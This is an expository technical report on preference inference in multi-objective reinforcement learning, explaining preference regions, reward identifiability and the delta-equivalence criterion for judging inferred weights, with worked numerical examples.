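# When two behaviours count as the same preference: policy equivalence under a similarity metric and a tolerance delta

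## Preferences as weights, and how they are read from behaviour

Preference inference means using a record of what an agent does to estimate what it wants. The agent may be a person or a program. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn to balance several goals. Researchers in this field usually express the estimate as weights, which are numbers for how much each goal counts.

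Suppose an agent gives its two goals weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and an observer watching it infers 0.7 and 0.3. In this agent's environment, both pairs lead to exactly the same behaviour, so the observer could never tell them apart by watching. Is the inference wrong?

An inferred weight can be slightly wrong as a number and still predict perfectly what the agent will do in a given setting. This is common. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, used a small simulated treasure hunt in which an agent gives up time to reach more valuable treasure. In their results, the same treasure is the best choice for every weight on treasure from 0.51 to 1.0, so 0.7 and 0.75 produce identical trips. They counted any inferred weight inside the right interval as correct. A later paper with the same main title, Lu, Mannion and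 Mason (2024), turned this scoring practice into a definition, under which two ways of behaving are equivalent if they differ by no more than a tolerance, delta, on a chosen measure of difference.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning describes a decision problem through the states, actions and rewards that pass between an agent and its environment (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A state is the agent's situation, such as its position on a map. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A reward is a number it receives after acting, high for good results and low or negative for bad ones. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the cycle repeats. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state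 and action.

A policy is the rule that specifies, for each state, the agent's action or a probability for each available action. A demonstration is a recorded run of a policy. The observer may have the sequence of states, the actions, the rewards, or only the total reward.

That total is called the return. In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, it is usually a plain sum. If a task has no natural end, a plain sum could grow without limit, so researchers multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. The return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + .... With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step contributes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and distant rewards count almost in full as γ approaches 1.

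Discounting also affects which preferences an observer infers from behaviour. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or 10 at the third step. With γ = 0.9 it waits, because the later reward is worth 8.1 now, but with γ = 0.5 that reward is worth only 2.5, so the agent takes the 5. An observer who assumed the wrong discount factor could mistake impatience for a lack of interest in the larger reward. The methods discussed here take γ as given and infer only the weights.

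### Several objectives and one utility

Combining several objectives into a single reward hides the trade-offs between them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operator wants hydroelectric power and irrigation water but also a low risk of flooding. Hayes and colleagues keep the objectives separate, so each step yields a reward vector with one number for each objective. Adding up these vectors over a run (with discounting if the task calls for it) gives a return vector.

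The same policy can produce different totals on different runs. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes the return of a single run from the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs. A policy's return vector means this expected value from here on. An observer with a finite number of recordings can only approximate it. Lu and colleagues (2024) did so by averaging the cumulative rewards of 100 demonstrations for each set of weights.

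If one policy produces more power and another causes less flooding, their return vectors alone do not determine which is better. Ranking them requires a utility function, which turns each return vector into a single number. The simplest is a weighted sum. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, illustrate it with a mining company whose sites yield different amounts of several minerals. The weights are the normalised price per kilo of each mineral.

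Suppose there are two minerals, copper and zinc, and three policies, each of which sends the equipment to a different site.

| Site | Copper (kg) | Zinc (kg) | Utility with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Utility with weights 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| South | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first entry is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, and the others are calculated in the same way. The North site has the highest utility under both pairs of weights, although the utilities differ. An owner with either preference sends the equipment to the North site, so the observer sees the same choice.

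Preference weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Rescaling weights to sum to 1 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same positive number. In a road-crossing simulation, for example, Lu and colleagues list the weights of a cautious agent as 1, 50, 10, 50 and 1; dividing each by their total of 112 gives roughly 0.01, 0.45, 0.09, 0.45 and 0.01. Requiring non-negative weights does restrict which preferences can be represented. Lu and colleagues depart from this requirement in another simulation, where a competitive agent has a weight of −20 on its rival's success.

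A weight of 0.7 on copper means that one unit of copper adds 0.7 to utility, not that copper is 70 per cent of what matters. The weight therefore depends on the unit. If the copper is measured in grams instead, the same owner needs a far smaller weight on copper relative to zinc to make the same choices. Two agents' weights are comparable only if both agents face the same objectives on the same scales.

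Because multiplication distributes over addition, a weighted sum gives the same utility whether the weights are applied to each reward vector as it arrives or to the total at the end. An agent that knows its weights therefore faces an ordinary single-objective problem, which standard methods can solve. This also makes simulation practical for inference, since one can choose some weights, train an agent on them, and record what it does.

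In the table, no weights make the Mixed site the best choice. North is better than South when the weight on copper exceeds 7/12 (about 0.58), and South is better below that. Even at the crossing point, both have a utility of 5.5, against 5.0 for Mixed. Yet an owner with customers for both minerals might sensibly prefer the Mixed site, and no weighted sum can represent that preference. Roijers and colleagues use a similar example. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cautions that a linear utility is simple to implement but may fail to capture the intended behaviour. An observer who assumes linear weights will still infer a pair of weights from a trip to the Mixed site, but they will be misleading.

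### From behaviour back to weights

Lu and colleagues (2023) define preference inference as determining a user's preference over objectives and representing it numerically, for instance as a vector of weights. They want to infer the weights because people find it hard to state them. A portfolio manager may know that profit matters more to her than risk but have no obvious way to choose between a weight of 0.7 and 0.8 on profit. Her past choices may be a better guide than her introspection. Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, and that preferences alone determine the expected rewards that the observer sees.

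One older approach, which the two papers use as a baseline, is to guess some weights, train an agent on them, compare the agent's cumulative rewards with the demonstrator's, and try again. Lu, Mannion and Mason instead do the training in advance. They train an agent that can act on many different weights, run it across the range of possible weights, and record the cumulative rewards each time. They then train a neural network to predict the weights from the rewards, minimising the squared error in the predicted weights.

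In the treasure hunt, every weight on treasure from 0.51 to 1.0 leads to the same trip, so the network sees the same rewards paired with many different weights. It minimises squared error by guessing the average of those weights, which is about 0.755 if the weights are sampled evenly. The network's output for treasure was 0.75. A demonstrator with a true weight of 0.95 would get the same estimate, because it would make the same trip. The second digit of an inferred weight can therefore reflect how the researchers sampled their training data rather than anything about the demonstrator.

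Preference inference is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from demonstrations. In preference inference, the observer already knows the objectives and estimates only their relative importance. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a reward function can have 400 separate values, while the weights on two objectives have only one free number. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the general problem of inferring a reward function as ill-posed, since many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.

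The distinction between the two is not sharp. Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable properties of a state or action such as the type of terrain underfoot. Under this assumption, Shah and colleagues formulate the task as finding weights whose optimal policy has the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator's. If the features are the objectives, the observer is looking for preference weights. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 rules out setting every weight to zero, but different weights can still explain the same behaviour. In the North site example, any weight on copper above 7/12 explains the trip equally well.

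Here "preference" means weights over known objectives, as it does in the work of Lu, Mannion and Mason and of Shah and colleagues. Two neighbouring lines of research use the term differently. In *preference-based* reinforcement learning, a preference is a judgement that one stretch of behaviour is better than another. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encodes this judgement as a number p equal to 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a tie or an unclear verdict, and attaches a weight vector to each comparison because the verdict can change with the weights. *LEMUR* (2026) also treats the objectives as unknown and learns them from the conflicting judgements of several teachers.

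### Distance and equivalence

The numerical difference between an inferred weight and the true one is a poor test of the inference. In the mining example, weights on copper of 0.57 and 0.60 differ by only 0.03 but send the equipment to different sites, while 0.60 and 0.95 send it to the same one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the corresponding problem for whole reward functions, which can be numerically far apart and rank all policies identically, or close together and rank them in opposite order. It makes more sense to compare the behaviours that the weights lead to, which requires a way to measure how much behaviours differ.

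Mathematicians call a measure d a pseudometric if it never gives a negative number and meets three conditions:

- d(x, x) = 0, so that nothing is at a distance from itself;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so that direction does not matter;
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct way (the triangle inequality).

A metric also requires that x and y be the same thing whenever d(x, y) = 0, whereas a pseudometric can assign distance 0 to distinct things. The distance between points on a map is a metric.

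A pseudometric can put two different policies at distance 0, which is often what one wants when comparing behaviour. Suppose two policies both reach the North site, one by the east road and one by the west road, and bring back the same 8 kg of copper and 2 kg of zinc. The policies differ because they prescribe different actions, but a measure that compares only return vectors puts them at distance 0. That measure is therefore a pseudometric on policies, though it can be a proper metric on the return vectors themselves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a similar result for distances between reward functions, which are metrics or pseudometrics depending on which functions one treats as identical. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) uses a pseudometric because different reward functions can have the same optimal policies.

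The applied literature uses "metric" more loosely. Lu and colleagues use it for any measure of the difference between two demonstrations, and the metric d in their definition need not meet all the conditions above.

An equivalence relation is a rule for treating things as the same. It must be reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x) and transitive (if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z). "Has the same birthday as" is an example. An equivalence relation sorts objects into groups, with each object in exactly one group, so it suits the idea that two behaviours express "the same" preference. Every pseudometric d defines an equivalence relation in which x and y are equivalent when the distance d(x, y) is 0. The first two properties follow directly from the definition of a pseudometric, and the third follows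 from the triangle inequality, because d(x, z) can be at most 0 + 0.

### Two jobs for a notion of equivalence

Lu and colleagues use policy equivalence for two purposes. The first is to accept an inferred weight that yields the same behaviour as the true weight, even though the numbers differ. This answers the opening question, because the inference counts as correct if 0.7 and 0.75 lead to the same policy.

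That verdict holds for one environment. Suppose the mining company opens a fourth site with 6 kg of copper and 7.5 kg of zinc. An owner with a weight of 0.75 on copper stays at the North site, which has a utility of 6.5 against 6.375 for the new one. An owner with a weight of 0.7 moves to the new site, which has a utility of 6.45 against 6.2 for North. If the true weight is 0.75, an observer who inferred 0.7 would now predict the wrong site, even though the two weights were equivalent before the new site opened. This matters if the observer plans to use the weights in a new setting, but not if the aim is only to predict the agent where it already operates.

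The second purpose of the tolerance is to avoid rejecting a correct inference because the demonstration was imperfect. Suppose the owner with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 sends the equipment north but works carelessly and brings back 7.6 kg of copper and 1.9 kg of zinc. The observer infers weights of 0.7 and 0.3, works out the best policy for them, and obtains 8 and 2. The observer has identified the right site, but the two return vectors differ, so a test that required distance 0 would reject the inference. A tolerance prevents this false negative, but it must be small enough to distinguish a trip to the South site from a careless trip to the North.

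The evidence on whether a tolerance can serve both purposes begins with mathematical argument and an exact calculation on a benchmark with known preference regions, which are the ranges of weights that share an optimal return vector. Simulation experiments with artificial demonstrators come next, followed by studies that use preference queries and human judgements.

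## Which preferences produce the same optimal behaviour

If the tolerance is zero, two preferences are equivalent when they make exactly the same behaviour optimal. An observer learns more from a behaviour when the set of preferences that share it is smaller. For a single environment, that set is usually infinite. The earliest results concern whole reward functions, where the ambiguity is greatest. Weights over known objectives are a special case with simpler geometry.

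### Rewards that explain one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. To test a reward function, they compare the policy's action in each state with every other action, assuming that the agent returns to the policy after that one step. If no other action raises the discounted total reward in any state, the policy is optimal under that reward function.

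Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the test in matrix form, for rewards that depend only on the agent's state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities if the agent always takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the discounted total reward from each state onwards. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives the advantage of the policy's action over a.

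Suppose a robot is either in the workshop or in the yard, and at each step it can stay or switch. Its policy is to go to the yard and stay there. All the inequalities then reduce to the single requirement that the yard's reward be at least as high as the workshop's. Rewards of 0 for the workshop and 1 for the yard meet this requirement, as do −50 and −49, or 3 and 1,000.

Each inequality is linear in the rewards, so the reward functions that satisfy it form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through zero. The reward functions that explain the policy are those that lie in every half-space. A world with 100 states and four actions gives up to 300 inequalities, three for each state. But they are never enough to determine a single non-zero reward function, because doubling every reward leaves them all true.

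Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this set the behavioural equivalence class of a policy. They define it for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

BEC(π) = {w : π is optimal for the reward R(s) = w · φ(s)},

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. The half-space conditions become w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0. Here μ(s,a) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Action a must be one that is optimal in s, and b can be any alternative.

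An observer rarely sees a whole policy. For a set of demonstrations, Brown and Niekum keep only the inequalities for the recorded states and actions, so the class is at least as large as it is for the full policy. Their example is a grid of six cells, five white and one grey, in which the run ends at the top left. The full policy implies that white and grey both have negative weights, and that grey is bad enough for the agent to avoid even when starting at the top right. One recorded trip shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two weights could be equal. A trip from the top right would have revealed as much as the full policy. How much an observer learns from an optimal agent therefore depends on where the agent starts.

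### Agreement in every environment

The robot's rewards of 0 and 1 are equivalent to 3 and 1,000 in a strong sense, because both pairs have the same optimal policies in every environment with those two states. Other rewards have the same optimal policies in one environment but different ones in another. Amin and Singh therefore use a stricter definition, in which two rewards on the same states are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies for every set of actions, every set of transition probabilities and every discount factor.

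Adding a constant c to every state's reward passes this test, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's discounted total reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also passes, because it only changes the unit. Amin and Singh prove that no other kind of change passes. They standardise each reward function by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by its range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two non-constant reward functions are equivalent exactly when their standardised forms are identical.

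A small example shows why other changes fail. Suppose one agent has rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 for places A, B and C, and another has 0, 0.6 and 1. If they can go wherever they like, both go to C and stay. Suppose instead that every place offers the same two actions, one leading to B and the other to A or C with equal probability. The second action gives an average reward of 0.5, so the first agent always takes it and the second agent always chooses B.

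Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged only because Amin and Singh consider tasks that never end. If a run stops when the agent reaches a treasure, an extra reward of 1 per step makes longer trips more attractive.

Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which remains in every environment, from experimental ambiguity, which another environment could remove. They show that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate the experimental ambiguity, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, since every behaviour is optimal under it.

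Positive scaling can change the optimal behaviour when the agent's own reward is added to a known task reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study this case in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a driver whose courtesy to others applies to every task and who has a separate reward for parking. Suppose that parking in a certain spot earns 1.5 but boxes in a neighbour, which carries a penalty of 1. The driver parks there. If the penalty doubles to 2, the driver looks elsewhere, so the two courtesy rewards are not equivalent. Amin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, only adding a constant to the agent's own reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour.

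The observer can also use the known task reward to measure the unknown reward. In the proof, the person can stay in a state or move to a reference state whose reward is zero by convention. The observer adds a known reward to staying and sees whether the person stays. Each demonstration halves the range in which the unknown reward can lie, so ten demonstrations reduce a range of 2 to about 0.002.

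### Potential shaping

Rewards often depend on the whole transition, meaning the state s, the action a and the next state s′. There is then more room for harmless changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that optimal policies stay the same under potential shaping, which is the change

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, assigns any number to each state. The reason is that the additions cancel along a run. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) disappear, and so do those for each later state. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀.

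Suppose the potential is 10 on a bridge and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Stepping onto the bridge adds 9. Stepping off at the next move subtracts 10, or 9 after discounting, so crossing adds nothing in total. If the designer gave the bonus of 9 without the later subtraction, the agent might walk on and off the bridge forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known faults in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

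Conversely, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than potential shaping and positive scaling may alter the optimal policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, even for observers with certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions, potential shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The result for state rewards is a special case. If the reward depends only on the state of arrival, the added term cannot depend on where the agent came from, so Φ must have the same value k everywhere and the added term is the constant (γ − 1)k.

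Unlike a constant shift, potential shaping in general preserves optimal behaviour only under the discount factor used to construct it. With γ = 0.5, the bridge bonus becomes 9 − 5 = 4, and the agent may take a detour to collect it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a method cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, it cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under another discount factor, except in worlds where actions have no effect on the next state. It also proves a similar result for when the transition probabilities change.

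Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) study shaping for reward vectors in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If each objective has its own potential, shaping shifts every policy's return vector by the same amount, so with linear utility the comparison between any two policies is unchanged for all weights.

### Same optimal policies and same ordering

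Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose one state has three actions, worth 5, 4 and 0 under one reward and 5, 0 and 4 under another. Two agents that each optimise one of these rewards will always take the first action, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If that action becomes unavailable, one agent takes the second and the other takes the third.

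Two reward functions can rank actions the same way but rank policies differently. For example, one might give three actions rewards of 5, 4 and 0, and the other 5, 1 and 0. Under both, a policy that tosses a coin between the first and third actions earns 2.5 per step on average. This is worse than always taking the second action when that action earns 4, but better when it earns 1.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards order all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes. These are potential shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. An example of the third is changing the rewards for a fair coin flip from 1 for either side to 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Far more changes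 preserve the optimal policies but not the full ordering, because the rewards of inferior actions can change as long as those actions stay inferior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that every environment, except those with a single state and two actions, has pairs of rewards with the same optimal policies but different orderings.

An imperfect agent can reveal more about its preferences than a perfect one. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, so it makes worse mistakes less often. The same paper proves that the complete policy of such an agent determines the whole ordering. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose objective includes a term that similarly favours randomness, and find that observing them under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different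 environments, narrows the ambiguity further. Both results assume that the observer knows how the mistakes arise. If the agent is careless in some unknown way, the observer could infer the wrong preferences from how often it takes each action.

### Coverage sets and corner weights

An observer who already knows the objectives has much less ambiguity to resolve. The weights sum to 1, so they cannot be rescaled, and the reward for each objective is known, so it cannot be shifted or shaped. If the objectives can vary independently, the remaining ambiguity comes from the experiment.

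For any weights, some policy has the highest utility. Roijers and colleagues define a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights and in which each policy is optimal for some weights. Such a set need not be unique, because two policies with the same return vector are interchangeable and the set needs only one of them.

Suppose the available policies have return vectors (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4). Let the weights on the first and second objectives be 1 − w and w. The utility of (3, 2) is then 3(1 − w) + 2w = 3 − w.

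| Return vector | Utility | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 − 4w | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/3 |
| (3, 2) | 3 − w | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1/3 ≤ w ≤ 3/5 |
| (0, 4) | 4w | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3/5 ≤ w ≤ 1 |

Each utility is a straight line in w. The highest line at each w forms a surface made of straight pieces, which bends where the optimal policy changes. The weights at these bends are the corner weights. The first is w = 1/3, where 4 − 4w = 3 − w, and the second is w = 3/5, where 3 − w = 4w. The three intervals in the last column are the preference regions. Each region contains all the weights for which one return vector is optimal.

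The lines for (4, 0) and (0, 4) also cross, at w = 1/2, but both are worth only 2 there while (3, 2) is worth 2.5. The optimal policy stays the same, so this crossing is not a corner. But the second-best policy changes from (4, 0) at w = 0.4 to (0, 4) at w = 0.55. Weights in the same region share an optimal policy but can rank the other policies differently, just as whole reward functions can.

With more objectives, researchers find the corners as the vertices of a polyhedron. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) defines this polyhedron as the set of points (w₁, ..., w_d, v) where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and v is at least as large as every policy's utility. In the example, its vertices are at w = 0, 1/3, 3/5 and 1. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) counts the extremes,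 where one objective has all the weight, as special cases of corner weights. This report uses the term only for weights where regions meet.

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and the regions are polygons within it. Suppose three policies have the return vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each is optimal where its own objective has the largest weight. All three regions meet at the point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and two policies tie along each line from that point to the midpoint of an edge.

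Corner weights also let a researcher find the coverage set without trying every weight. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on a theorem that the largest possible improvement over the policies found so far lies at a corner of their utility surface. If a researcher has found only (4, 0) and (0, 4), the corner is at w = 1/2. Training an agent at that weight produces (3, 2), an improvement of 0.5. The new corners are at 1/3 and 3/5, and training at those produces nothing better, so the set is complete. The paper also uses the corners to assign weights to demonstrations, which is a form of preference inference.

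In a large problem, the search for a coverage set may stop before the set is complete. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), for example, replaces the usual stopping rule with a maximum number of rounds. An observer who relies on an incomplete set may overestimate the region of preferences that share an optimal policy, because a missing policy would have been optimal in part of that region.

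### The shape of a region

Every preference region is convex, which means that any mixture of two weight vectors in the region is also in the region. Let V be the return vector that defines the region, and let u and w be two weight vectors for which V is optimal. For any return vector V′ that another policy can achieve, u · V ≥ u · V′ and w · V ≥ w · V′. Now take a mixture m = λu + (1 − λ)w, with λ between 0 and 1. Its entries are non-negative and sum to 1, so m is a valid weight vector. Then

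m · V = λ(u · V) + (1 − λ)(w · V) ≥ λ(u · V′) + (1 − λ)(w · V′) = m · V′.

V is therefore optimal for m as well. This proof holds for any number of policies or objectives. With two objectives, a convex region is an interval, so an observer who knows that weights of 0.4 and 0.55 both lead to (3, 2) does not need to test any weight between them.

Neighbouring regions share their boundary. Just below w = 1/3, (4, 0) is at least as good as (3, 2), and just above it the reverse is true. Since both utilities change continuously with w, they must be equal at the corner, where each is 8/3. Because of this tie, sharing an optimal policy is not transitive. An agent with w = 0.2 shares (4, 0) with an agent at the corner, and the agent at the corner shares (3, 2) with an agent at w = 0.5, but the agents at 0.2 and 0.5 have no optimal policy in common. Having exactly the same set of optimal policies is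 transitive, but it puts each corner in a separate equivalence class.

Brown and Niekum prove that a learner who adopts any non-constant reward in the demonstrator's equivalence class loses nothing by the demonstrator's standards. At a corner, this result depends on how the learner breaks ties. Suppose the demonstrator's weight is 0.2 and the learner infers 1/3. The estimate lies in the right region, but (3, 2) ties for optimal at 1/3, so the learner may choose it, and it is worth 2.8 to the demonstrator instead of 3.2.

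If an agent alternates between (4, 0) and (3, 2), and the observer is sure that both choices are optimal, the agent's weight must be exactly 1/3. Without such a tie, optimal behaviour in one environment only narrows the weights to a region. For example, an agent that follows (3, 2) could have any weight from 1/3 to 3/5. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) therefore scores its estimates both by their similarity to the true preferences and by regret, the utility lost by acting on them.

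A second environment can narrow the interval. If the agent that chose (3, 2) later faces only (4, 0) and (0, 4) and takes (4, 0), its weight on the second objective is at most 1/2. Together, the two choices place the weight between 1/3 and 1/2. More environments can narrow this range further, but an interval of possible weights will remain as long as the agent strictly prefers what it chooses and the observer sees finitely many choices among finitely many policies.

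## The definition of delta-equivalence and the limits on delta

An observer can place an agent in the right preference region with certainty only if the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows its return vector exactly. But people make mistakes and recordings are finite, so Lu and colleagues first define equivalence as exact agreement and then add a tolerance.

### Three definitions

Their definitions compare sets of demonstrations. Suppose the observer has one set from policy π₁ and another from policy π₂, and d(π₁, π₂) stands for the difference between the sets under the chosen metric. The two policies are equivalent under d if

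d(π₁, π₂) = 0.

Lu and colleagues then define a regional policy set for each corner weight. It contains all the equivalent policies that maximise utility at that weight. Finally, they relax the exact condition. Two policies are delta-equivalent under d if

d(π₁, π₂) ≤ δ,

where δ (delta) is a threshold that the observer fixes in advance. Lu and colleagues give the mean squared error between cumulative rewards as an example of d.

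An inference counts as correct if the optimal policy for the inferred weights is delta-equivalent to the demonstrator's policy. In the mining example, the careless owner's return vector was (7.6, 1.9) and the optimal one was (8, 2). The Euclidean distance between them is √(0.4² + 0.1²), or about 0.41, so the observer accepts the inference if delta is at least that large.

Lu and colleagues require delta to be small enough to keep the regions separate and large enough to allow for minor faults. They give neither a numerical value nor a formula for delta, and in some environments no value meets both requirements.

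### Naming a region

The regional policy set needs a small repair first, because Lu and colleagues use a corner weight to identify a region, but each corner belongs to at least two regions. In the example with return vectors (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4), the policies with (4, 0) and (3, 2) tie at w = 1/3. They are about 2.2 apart, so a metric on returns does not make them equivalent, and the regional policy set for that corner could be either one. The number of corners also differs from the number of regions, since there are three regions but only two corners, or four corners counting the extremes at 0 and 1.

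It is better to identify a region by its interior, the weights for which its return vector is strictly better than every other achievable return vector. Interiors cannot overlap, because two return vectors cannot each be strictly better than the other at the same weight. The regional policy set is then every policy with that return vector. If an inferred weight falls exactly on a corner, the observer can report a tie.

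Some policies are optimal without having a region of their own. An agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between (4, 0) and (3, 2) has an expected return vector of (3.5, 1). This mixed policy ties for best at w = 1/3 and is worse than one of those two at every other weight.

### When behaviour is random

Requiring d = 0 between two sets of recordings causes a different problem, because a policy can then fail to be equivalent to itself. Suppose a policy earns 0 or 10 on each run with equal probability. One set of 100 runs might average 4.7 and another 5.4, so the distance between the sets is 0.7 even though they come from the same policy.

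The definition works if d compares expected return vectors. The observer can then estimate the distance from the recordings, but has to allow for sampling error.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* that exact equivalence is rare among policies that can vary continuously, as neural networks usually can. Partly for this reason, they replace a yes-or-no relation with distances between policies.

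### The range of workable thresholds

Assume for now that the observer knows all expected returns exactly and that d satisfies the triangle inequality. Whether a suitable delta exists depends on two quantities:

- demonstrator slack, s, which is the largest distance between a demonstrator's behaviour and the optimal behaviour for its own preference;
- separation, D, which is the smallest distance between the optimal behaviours of two different preference regions.

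Let X be the demonstrator's return vector, T the optimal return vector for its true region, and F the optimal return vector for some other region. An observer who infers a weight in the true region compares X with T. Since d(X, T) ≤ s, the observer accepts this correct inference whenever δ ≥ s.

An observer who infers a weight in the wrong region compares X with F. By the triangle inequality,

d(T, F) ≤ d(T, X) + d(X, F).

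The left side is at least D, and the first term on the right is at most s. It follows that d(X, F) ≥ D − s, so the observer is certain to reject the wrong inference if δ < D − s. Both guarantees hold when

s ≤ δ < D − s.

Such a delta exists only if D > 2s, meaning that the optimal behaviours of different regions must be more than twice as far apart as a demonstrator can stray from its own optimum.

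In the mining example, the North site yields (8, 2) and the South site (3, 9), so the separation is √74, or about 8.60. The Mixed site does not count because no weights make it the best choice. If no owner is further from the optimum than the careless one, the slack is 0.41 and any delta from 0.41 up to 8.19 works.

A new option can shrink this range. When the site with (6, 7.5) opens, it is optimal for weights on copper between 1/3 and about 0.73. It lies 5.85 from North and 3.35 from South, so the separation falls to 3.35. A delta of 5, which was safe before, would now let the observer confuse owners who prefer the new site with owners who prefer South. The largest slack the observer can tolerate falls from just under 4.30 to just under 1.68. A threshold is therefore specific to one environment, as an inferred region is.

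A single delta also must work for the closest pair of regions, even if the others are far apart. The observer could instead choose a separate threshold for each region. The threshold for region j must be at least the slack of demonstrators in j. For every other region i, it must also be smaller than the distance from j to i minus the slack of demonstrators in i. This allows a looser threshold for North and a stricter one for South.

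If D ≤ 2s, choosing delta more carefully may not help. Suppose only the North and South sites are open, and owners can stray as far as 4.4 from their optimum. An owner who wants copper and one who wants zinc might both go to the wrong site half the time and average 5.5 kg of each mineral. That result is 4.30 from each optimum, and no test that uses only average returns could tell them apart.

The condition covers the worst case, but many real mistakes are less likely to be confused with another preference. An owner who goes north and loses three-quarters of the load ends up with (2, 0.5). This is 6.18 from the North optimum, and a delta that large is far too big for the guarantee. But the outcome is 8.56 from the South optimum, so a delta of 7 would still identify the owner's preference correctly. Losing the same share of both minerals, however large, never brings this owner closer than 8.0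 to the South optimum. Mistakes that trade one objective for another are more likely to be misidentified, because they look like a different preference.

In practice, the observer rarely knows s. A researcher who adds faults to a simulated agent can measure it because the agent's true weights are known. To measure a person's slack, the observer would need to know what the person wanted, which is what the observer is trying to infer. The observer could instead give the person a practice task with stated goals and measure how far the result falls short, but the person may perform differently on their own tasks.

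### Squared error

The derivation relies on the triangle inequality, which squared error violates. For returns of 0, 1 and 2 on a single objective, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4.

Applying the bound D − s directly to squared errors gives a threshold that is too large. Suppose the optimal returns for two regions are 0 and 3, and the demonstrator's squared slack is 1. The squared separation is 9, so any delta below 8 would be safe under the bound. But a demonstrator who should earn 0 might earn 1, and the squared distance from 1 to the wrong optimum of 3 is only 4. With delta at 5, the observer would accept the wrong region.

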